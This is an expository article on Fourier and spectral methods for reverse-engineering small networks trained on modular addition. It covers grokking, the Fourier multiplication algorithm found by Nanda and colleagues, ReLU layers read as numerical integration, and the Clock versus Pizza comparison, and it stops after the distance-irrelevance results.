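# Fourier and spectral analysis for reverse-engineering what neural networks learn

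## Modular arithmetic, grokking and the Fourier transform of a network

Fourier analysis rewrites a function as a sum of waves. Researchers use it to reverse-engineer neural networks by looking for waves in the numbers inside a trained network and trying to infer from them what procedure the network carries out. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and the effect each part has on the next. Fourier methods work best on tasks with a repeating structure, and much of the research uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock.

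### The task and the network

Modular addition adds two numbers a and b, divides the sum by a whole number p, called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. For p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. Clocks use p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Since a and b each run from 0 to p − 1, the addition table has p² entries, which is 12,769 for p = 113. Researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. Because the table is finite, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out, they can check every held-out pair instead of estimating from a sample. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, compare the task to the fruit fly in biology. The networks that solve it are small enough to inspect weight by weight and need so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them.

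The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in this encoding marks 3 as the neighbour of 4, or 0 as the neighbour of p − 1. So the network can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it occurs, as Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) stressed in *Grokking*. Any circle that later appears inside the network must therefore come from training.

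The network first multiplies the one-hot vector by an embedding matrix, which selects one column of learned numbers, the embedding of that input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention comes next. For each position in the input, it computes weights over the positions available to it and takes the weighted sum of their contents. Here the input is "a b =", and attention combines information about a and b at the equals sign. The next step is a hidden layer, also called an MLP, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A final matrix turns the hidden layer's values into p logits, one score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

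Many studies use networks without attention. For example, the network of Pearce and colleagues looks up a column of weights for each of the two inputs, adds the columns, applies a ReLU in each of 24 neurons, and outputs an answer modulo 67.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Most of these experiments add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so favours solutions with small weights.

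### Grokking

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted this half almost perfectly in under a thousand steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step one million. They used the name grokking for generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) measures the delay by dividing the step at which test accuracy passes some threshold by the step at which training accuracy passes it. This ratio is around a thousand for the division run, though it varies with the threshold.

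Grokking depends heavily on the amount of training data, the weight decay and the size of the model. Networks take longer to generalise when they have less training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries available for training, Power and colleagues found that a further cut of 1 per cent lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. According to Pearce and colleagues, a network with too little weight decay only memorises, with more it groks, with more again it generalises straight away, and with too much it learns nothing. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of model sizes that grok consistently narrows as the modulus grows, and at p = 193, 197 and 199 no size in the sample showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

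Whether a network groks also depends partly on chance. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeatedly trained a small transformer, with 11,856 parameters, on moduli up to ten. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which rounding errors accumulate, changed whether the model grokked in 49 of 300 runs but left the overall success rate about the same. Ootani counts a run as grokking once held-out accuracy reaches 70 per cent, a looser standard than Zhao's, and the delays in these runs are short. Even so, a single training run is weak evidence about grokking.

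Researchers also disagree about what causes grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. But the division run above grokked without weight decay, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites further work in which plain gradient descent without it was enough. The same paper reviews the rival explanations and concludes that nobody has yet unified them. Weight decay seems to have a strong effect on grokking but not to be necessary for it.

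Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic data. The definition has to be adapted for language-model pre-training because, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains, the model sees most of its text about once and has no test set drawn from the same task. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, addressed this by sorting grammar questions by whether the key phrase had appeared verbatim in the training text. For five grammatical constructions, accuracy rose first on the phrases that had appeared and later on the others.

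None of that involves waves. Waves can also appear without grokking. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained most of their networks on the complete table, which left no held-out set on which to observe grokking, and still found clean waves in the weights. Grokking concerns when a network generalises, while Fourier structure concerns what the network has learned once it does. Research on the two developed together mainly because both are often studied using modular arithmetic.

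### From a list of numbers to its frequencies

Power and colleagues had already found a hint of that structure when they drew a two-dimensional map of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. Stepping through the numbers by eights traced a loop on the map. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) measures how strong this kind of repeating pattern is at each frequency.

Take a list of p numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with p odd. The DFT rewrites it as a constant plus waves:

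xₙ = A₀ + Σ Aₖ cos(2πkn/p + φₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2

The wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the list, so its period, the number of entries per cycle, is T = p/k. Its amplitude Aₖ is its height, its phase φₖ is how far along its cycle it starts, and its power is the amplitude squared, up to a constant that varies between authors. The transform is a change of coordinates that loses no information, and it replaces the list's p numbers with p others: one constant, (p − 1)/2 amplitudes and (p − 1)/2 phases. Software usually computes it with complex numbers, Fₖ = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/p), where the size of Fₖ gives the amplitude and its angle gives the phase. For a list of real numbers, frequencies k and p − k then carry the same information, so plots for p = 113 stop at frequency 56.

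A list of five numbers is enough to show how a Fourier transform turns a wave into a peak. The cosine of frequency 2 has the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, which do not look much like a wave. To measure how much of frequency 2 the list contains, we multiply it entry by entry with that same cosine and add the products: 1 + 0.65 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.65 = 2.5. The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, and multiplying the list by it gives products that cancel: 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The constant and the sine waves also give zero, so the list contains only frequency 2. If we move each entry one place along, the list becomes −0.81, 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31. The peak keeps its height and only the phase changes, by 144 degrees, so the two lists have the same power plot.

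By contrast, the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has Fₖ = 1 for every k, so its power is the same at all frequencies. Every list has a Fourier transform, so "the network contains frequencies" is true even of random weights. When a paper does have a finding, it is that the spectrum is sparse, with a few large coefficients and the rest close to zero.

Sparsity depends in turn on the order of the list, which the analyst chooses. Power and colleagues note that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is equivalent to adding modulo p − 1 once the numbers are relabeled. If a network had learned waves for multiplication, an analyst would therefore see them only after putting the numbers in the right order.

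### Two inputs at once

Embeddings depend on one number. Quantities deeper in the network depend on both a and b, and they fill a p × p grid. The two-dimensional DFT writes such a grid as a sum of products, each a wave in a times a wave in b; in practice one transforms every column and then every row. An arbitrary grid can need any frequency for a together with any other for b. A grid whose values depend only on a + b is far more restricted, because of the school identity

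cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), with w = 2πk/p

Both factors of each product have the same frequency, so a network that has computed the sum should have small blocks of nonzero coefficients only where the frequency in a matches the frequency in b.

The transform to use depends on what the array's entries represent. The sizes below are from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, with p = 113.

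| Array | Size | Transform |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 128 × 113 | One-dimensional, over the input number |
| Activation of one hidden neuron | 113 × 113 | Two-dimensional, over (a, b) |
| Map from hidden neurons to logits | 113 × 512 | One-dimensional, over the answer c |
| Logits | 113 × 113 × 113 | Two-dimensional, over (a, b), for each answer c |

For plotting, Nanda and colleagues reduce the remaining axis of an array (the 128 embedding dimensions, for example) to a single length for each sine or cosine. The resulting chart is readable but loses most of the phase information, which can be important. In the networks of He and colleagues, each hidden neuron has one frequency, and the phase of its output weights is twice the phase of its input weights, a relationship that a power spectrum cannot show.

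### Why waves suit addition

A wave can be written in complex form as χₖ(x) = e^(2πikx/p). Since the exponential of a sum is a product, χₖ(x + c) = χₖ(c) χₖ(x), so shifting the input by c multiplies the whole wave by the constant χₖ(c). Geometrically, χₖ places each number x on a circle at the angle 2πkx/p. Adding c to x adds a fixed angle, 2πkc/p, and adding p gives a whole number of full turns, which leaves the point where it was. Adding angles therefore matches addition mod p.

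The answer can also be written in terms of waves. Zhao gives an identity in which the average of χₖ(a + b − c) over all p frequencies is 1 if c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A table of p² separate facts thus reduces to a set of waves that every entry shares.

A network can use fewer frequencies than the identity does, but a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the wrong ones. Suppose the logit for answer c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The correct c has the largest logit, 1. With p = 113, the best wrong answers score cos(2π/113), about 0.998. Because 113 is prime, this holds for every nonzero k, and changing k only changes which wrong answers come that close. When several frequencies are added together, the correct answer gets 1 from each, while a wrong answer that nearly matches on one frequency scores lower on another. Pearce and colleagues think their network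 settles on several frequencies because the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer, which lowers the loss without larger weights. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses this general approach with five frequencies.

A compact solution therefore exists, but Zhao notes that this does not guarantee gradient descent will find it. A network with enough parameters can always memorise its training examples instead.

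### Two meanings of "spectral"

In this literature, "spectrum" can mean the strength of each frequency in a signal, as it has so far, or the set of eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn; singular values are the corresponding factors for a matrix of any shape, along perpendicular directions. Muckatira and colleagues use the matrix sense when they compute an "effective rank" for grammar. They scale the singular values of a matrix of internal states to sum to one, take the entropy, and exponentiate it. The result is roughly the number of independent directions that the grammatical information occupies. Effective rank involves no frequencies, and shuffling the rows of the matrix does not change it, whereas shuffling a list changes its Fourier transform.

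The two senses of "spectral" are sometimes connected. By the shift identity above, waves are the eigenvectors of the operation "move every entry along by c". In the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, the map from hidden neurons to logits has a rank of approximately ten, with a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. From here on, "spectral" refers to frequencies, including in "spectral bias", the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying parts of a function first. Eigenvalues and singular values are discussed only where they are relevant to frequencies.

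### Four questions to put to a result

The evidence behind claims that a network "uses Fourier features" varies a good deal. Four questions help sort these claims. Does the network contain periodic structure? Can a simple probe extract the relevant information from it? Does the network itself use it? And does the proposed explanation account for the whole computation, including the network's mistakes?

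A DFT shows only whether periodic structure is present, and the significance of that structure depends on where it is found. Ootani's small transformer generalised without arranging its digits on the expected circle. Its outputs were periodic, but Ootani concedes that this is partly true by definition, since a correct table for addition modulo ten repeats every ten. Periodic embeddings are more informative, but they don't guarantee generalisation. Pearce and colleagues show a small network with periodic embeddings that began to generalise and then switched to memorising.

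A Fourier peak in a network's embeddings does not guarantee that a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, can recover the corresponding remainder. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this in *Convergent Evolution* with two language models trained on the same text, a transformer and an LSTM, which is an older recurrent design. Both developed a peak at period 10 in their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, and the LSTM's was larger. Yet a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues also prove that no linear probe can recover the remainder modulo T without power at period T and its harmonics. Even large power does not ensure that a probe will succeed, because variation among numbers with the same remainder can obscure the differences between remainders.

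Zhao cautions that a successful probe may pick up a concept that plays no part in the model's computation. For example, the embedding matrix in Nanda and colleagues' transformer has six prominent frequencies, but only five appear to matter to the later layers. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on the network. In ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting one frequency's coefficients to zero, and see whether the loss rises. In patching, they swap in the internal state from a different input.

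Completeness is the hardest standard for an explanation to meet, and researchers across the field disagree about it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that earlier work described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer turns one into the other. They ask for a bound on the explanation's error, derived from the weights without running all p² inputs. They do not count running the layer on every possible input as an explanation, since anyone could do that without understanding the network.

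Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, draw on program analysis to require that an explanation match the network both at each step and when the steps run in sequence, because small errors can compound. If each of ten steps is right on 99 per cent of inputs, the full sequence could, in the worst case, be wrong on 10 per cent. They argue that the evidence of Nanda and colleagues covers only the individual steps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) grades an explanation's faithfulness by how tight a guarantee of the network's accuracy it supports. It tested this on a small attention-only transformer that picks the largest number in a list. Even at that size, the main obstacle was the build-up of small errors with no structure that a proof could exploit.

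## Taking one trained network apart, frequency by frequency

Power and colleagues had seen a loop in a plot of output weights. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues then described the full procedure one trained transformer uses, and checked their description against the weights, the neurons and the effect of removing parts of the network. Later researchers studying Fourier features have mostly built on this analysis or disputed it.

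The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,800. Training ran for 40,000 passes over this data with strong weight decay, and accuracy on the remaining pairs came close to 100 per cent after around 10,000. The final loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4.7 for guessing evenly among the 113 answers, so the finished network puts nearly all its probability on the right answer.

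### The procedure

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication. As before, w is 2πk/p, the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle of frequency k.

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies. This is only a lookup, since column a of the matrix can hold any function of a.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer produce cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The cosine is cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and the sine is sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
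3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights.
4. The same output weights add the results for all the frequencies, and the sum is the logit for c.

Only step 2 multiplies a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b. Weight matrices alone cannot multiply two inputs together, so the network has to compute this product in its nonlinear parts.

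Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart, or 51.4 degrees. That puts 3 at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and 5 at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. Step 2 gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78

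These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The two angles actually add up to 411.4 degrees, but sines and cosines ignore the extra full turn, so the network needs no separate step for wrapping around. Steps 3 and 4 then give these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
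| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets the same three numbers in some order, and they always add up to −0.5.

With p = 7, even one frequency separates the right answer from the runners-up fairly well, with values of 1 and 0.62 respectively. With p = 113, the gap is only about 0.0015, so a single wave would need an amplitude of roughly 6,500 to put the right answer's logit ten units ahead, and weight decay penalizes weights that large. An error of 0.2% in the wave's height could also change the answer.

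Adding more frequencies quickly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14, on which an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 on frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high on both, but frequency 52 lowers its total. If we add the network's five frequencies with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores about 2.6.

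### Waves in the weights and the logits

The first evidence comes from Fourier transforms of the network's parts. The later layers use five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The weights that attention heads place on a and b vary periodically with the inputs, and so do the activations of the hidden neurons. In the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits, only 20 components are large. They form five two-by-two blocks, one for each key frequency, as they should if the network has computed a + b.

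The sparsity of the logits is more informative than their periodicity, which any correct network would show. A network that gave the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0 would have equal power at all 56 frequencies, so answering correctly does not require a network to use only five. Still, Nanda and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", and it shows only which waves are present.

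### Reading the output weights

Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from hidden neurons to logits using only ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The error was less than 0.55 per cent of the map's size. Each wave corresponds to a direction in the hidden layer, meaning a particular weighted sum of the 512 neurons.

The procedure predicts what those weighted sums should be. For example, the sum that feeds cos(wc) at frequency 14 should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)). Its two largest Fourier components turned out to be

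44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

This is the identity from step 2, with almost equal coefficients and the right signs. The fitting did not force the coefficients to match. Across the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with only five adjustable coefficients, explains 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the logits with this sum lowers the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

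This is much stronger evidence than the periodicity. It identifies what the hidden layer computes and shows that the output weights combine it as step 3 requires, but it doesn't explain how the hidden layer computes it.

### Neurons and attention heads

Nanda and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of pairs of them, explains more than 85 per cent of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and their output weights contain almost only that frequency. So the network runs roughly five copies of the procedure in parallel, one per frequency, and combines their results only when the output weights add them up.

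Part of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. Each head divides its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is close to

½ + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))

for some frequency and some constant γ, up to a shift in phase. The rest goes to b. Suppose the head also copies cos(wa) from the first position and cos(wb) from the second. Weighting each by its share and adding them gives

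½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square produces the term −2γ cos(wa) cos(wb), which is one of the products that step 2 needs.

Two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two both vary at frequency 42, but in opposite directions, so their products cancel. Together they just pass on a stronger copy of the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and these two heads compensate. So the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the hidden layer.

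### Removing and replacing parts

To test whether the fitted parts matter, Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
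| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. With the ten directions removed (last row of the table), the network does worse than it would by giving every answer equal probability, even though hundreds of other directions in the hidden layer remain intact.

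These results show that the network needs the key frequencies and can answer well with them alone, so the waves are unlikely to be a by-product. Nanda and colleagues later turned two of the ablations into measures of progress during training, called restricted loss and excluded loss.

The ablations are weaker evidence about the details. Editing the logits happens after the network has finished computing, so it can only show what the output is made of. Replacing a neuron with a formula fitted to its output shows that the formula is accurate, but does not explain why the neuron's weights produce that output. When a simplified network has a quarter of the original's loss, the two are not computing quite the same thing. The original contains something extra that makes it slightly worse, and the procedure does not explain what that is.

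Nanda and colleagues also simplified their analysis by ignoring a connection that lets information bypass the hidden layer. Cutting it leaves accuracy unchanged but roughly triples or quadruples the loss, depending on the method. They argue that this increase doesn't matter because the loss is so small. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the network's answers, but less so if the aim is to explain its logits exactly.

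The result held in other training runs. Four more networks of the same design each used three or four key frequencies, a different set every time, and removing those frequencies again raised the loss above that of a uniform guess. Nanda and colleagues report that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the procedure. The fit varies, though. For a network trained on 80 per cent of the table, cosines at its two key frequencies explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits.

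### How can a ReLU neuron multiply?

The single-frequency formulas fit 433 of the 512 neurons well but leave the other 79 without a clear role. A larger gap in the explanation concerns all 512, because a ReLU has no obvious way to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb).

One possible answer goes through squares, since products can be written in terms of them. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses the identity

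cos(w(a + b)) = ½(C² − S² − D)

where C is cos(wa) + cos(wb), S is sin(wa) + sin(wb), and D is cos(2wa) + cos(2wb). Eight ReLUs can trace the curve of a square with straight segments, to within 1/49 for inputs between −1 and 1. The construction needs 36 hidden neurons per frequency to get both the cosine and the sine. It proves that a ReLU layer can do the job. But its designers chose the weights by hand, so it is no evidence about what training produces.

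Yip and colleagues examined trained weights and found a more efficient method. They studied a simpler kind of transformer, with p = 59, in which attention always gives a and b a weight of one half. (A rival account of the algorithm, known as Pizza, also comes from this kind of network.) Because attention is fixed, the heads cannot multiply anything, so the 512 hidden neurons have to do all the multiplication.

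The main network they studied has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron responds to one frequency and writes to the same one. If a neuron's input phase is φ, its output phase is almost exactly 2φ. Among neurons that share a frequency, the input phases are scattered around the whole circle.

Those facts are enough to work out what the layer computes. A neuron with phase φ receives the average of two waves, and by a standard identity this is

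½(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(s + φ), with s = w(a + b)/2

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so it only scales the result and we can set it aside for now. The ReLU then sets the negative half of cos(s + φ) to zero. The neuron multiplies what is left by its output weight for answer c, which is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), and the logit for c is the sum of these contributions over all the neurons.

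Yip and colleagues' idea is to treat this sum as an estimate of the area under a curve, with each neuron as one thin rectangle. If there are many neurons and their phases cover the circle, the sum should be close to the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ, for φ from −π to π

To evaluate it, write θ for s + φ. Since 2s = w(a + b), the second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which expands to

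cos(2θ) cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin(2θ) sin(w(a + b − c))

The function ReLU(cos θ) is the same on both sides of zero and sin(2θ) has opposite signs there, so the second term contributes nothing. The first leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by the area under cos θ cos 2θ between −π/2 and π/2, which is 2/3. The integral is therefore

⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

which is exactly the score that step 3 of the procedure calls for.

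So the network gets the full angle w(a + b) from the ReLU's cut, and no neuron multiplies anything. A cosine with its negative half removed is no longer a pure wave, and its Fourier series includes a wave of twice the frequency. The input to the layer contains only half of the angle, and the cut doubles it. The doubled output phases pick out that component, while the others cancel across the neurons. If the factor we set aside is negative, the ReLU keeps the other half of the wave. This is the same as shifting φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a full turn and leaves the result unchanged.

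In an earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) draw the broader lesson that the useful quantity here exists only in the sum over neurons, and no single neuron represents much by itself. This differs from how researchers often think of a neuron, as a switch that detects whether some feature is present.

### How good is the approximation?

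The sum over neurons only approximates the integral. To prove the kind of error bound they require of an explanation, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear and integrates to zero, so they concentrated on |x|/2.

The curve's height changes by at most 2 per radian of φ, so inside each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φ to that neuron's phase. Adding this up over all the rectangles gives an upper bound that depends only on the neurons' phases and the widths of their rectangles, so it holds for every a, b and c. A further term covers output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

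The results below are percentages of the integral's average size. An upper bound of 100 per cent would be useless, because assuming that the layer always outputs zero would give the same bound.

| Frequency | Actual error, from running every input | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The small actual errors are good evidence that the integral describes this layer. The proof is much weaker evidence, because its upper bounds are ten to sixteen times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the approximation works so well. The phases are not evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbours average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as random placement. The sum overshoots where neurons crowd together and undershoots where they thin out, and these errors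 partly cancel. The proof cannot account for this cancellation. When Yip and colleagues applied the method to the whole ReLU instead of the |x|/2 part, the error bound for frequency 12 exceeded 100 per cent.

They also trained 150 more networks from other random starts. In 100 of the 151, each neuron wrote the same frequency it read. Across those 100 networks, the actual error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the key frequencies.

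### A correction at twice the frequency

The factor we set aside, which is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| once the sign is dealt with, multiplies the whole score. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, it is close to zero, and the right answer hardly stands out at that frequency. This factor alone would make the logits shrink for such pairs, but they mostly don't. A formula with the factor explains 86 per cent of the variance in the logits, and one without it explains 98 per cent.

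Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a small second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. A neuron that mainly uses frequency 12 also has a little of frequency 24. The phase of this second wave is about 2φ + π, and the same kind of integral shows that it adds

−(π/2) cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score, up to a constant. When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the addition is positive and largest just where the main term fails. An analyst who kept only the tallest peak in each neuron's spectrum would have thrown this away as noise and then predicted weaknesses that the network does not have.

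### The same pattern without a transformer

He et al. found a tidier version in networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. The 512 neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases are spread almost evenly and the neurons have nearly equal strength. They describe this as majority voting, in which each neuron gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels when enough neurons with different phases contribute.

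For their proofs they replaced the ReLU with squaring, and in that case the cancellation takes one line. Averaging (cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² cos(wc + 2φ) over all phases leaves

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The first term peaks at the right answer. The other two peak at wrong answers, c = 2a and c = 2b, but at half the height, so the right answer still scores highest. He et al. say that the network approximates a "flawed indicator function" because of these two extra peaks.

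Phase doubling is a special case of a more general rule. In the networks in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a and b have separate input weights, so their phases can differ, and the output phase approaches the sum of the two. When both inputs share one set of weights, that sum is twice the input phase.

None of this transfers automatically to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, where attention does some of the multiplying. Yip and colleagues have yet to prove a bound that covers every term of the logits, even for their own networks. They describe the method as highly labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools before it is practical for other networks. The method also relied on an integral with an exact solution, though they expect some of the steps to carry over to layers with no such integral.

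## Comparing many networks: do the same frequencies mean the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues' transformer and the networks that Yip and colleagues studied all place numbers on circles and produce scores close to cos(w(a + b − c)), but they combine the inputs differently. Some attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' transformer multiply waves of a by waves of b, while attention in Yip and colleagues' networks only averages the two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that these are two different algorithms, and called the one that multiplies the Clock and the one that averages the Pizza.

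The main comparison uses two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, so it always gives the inputs a and b equal weight. Model B has ordinary attention, which varies with the input. Both learned circular embeddings, and each scored about 99.8 per cent on a measure that reaches 100 per cent when the main directions of the embeddings are pure waves. A Fourier plot of the embeddings therefore gives no reason to suspect that the models use different algorithms.

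### Averaging two points on a circle

The Clock adds the angles of a and b, which takes products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which takes only addition. By the standard identities for sums of cosines and sines, the midpoint's coordinates are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

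So the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line. To find the answer, the network has to identify which of the p lines contains the midpoint. The points nearest to any one line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

The angle w(a + b)/2 is only half of what the network needs. Zhong and colleagues show how to double it using absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two agree at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. (The integral that Yip and colleagues found is a more accurate way of doing the same doubling.) The score for answer c then comes out as approximately

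|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

The extra factor causes trouble when a and b are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7, 2 is opposite 8 and 3 is opposite 9. All three midpoints are at the centre, but the sums are 8, 10 and 0, so the sum cannot be calculated from the midpoint alone. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but some come very close. With p = 59 and frequency 1, the factor for two numbers 29 apart is 0.027, which shrinks every difference between scores to under 3 per cent of its full size.

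Using several frequencies helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. Model A's three main frequencies are 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, the factor is 0.027 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

### Telling the two apart

One of Zhong and colleagues' two tests, gradient symmetricity, measures the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its two gradients should be identical. In an exact Clock with one frequency, the gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Over 100 random choices of a, b and c, the average similarity was 99.37 per cent for Model A and 33.36 per cent for Model B. Model B is therefore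 clearly not a Pizza, but its similarity is too far above zero for an exact Clock.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference fully determines the logit and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

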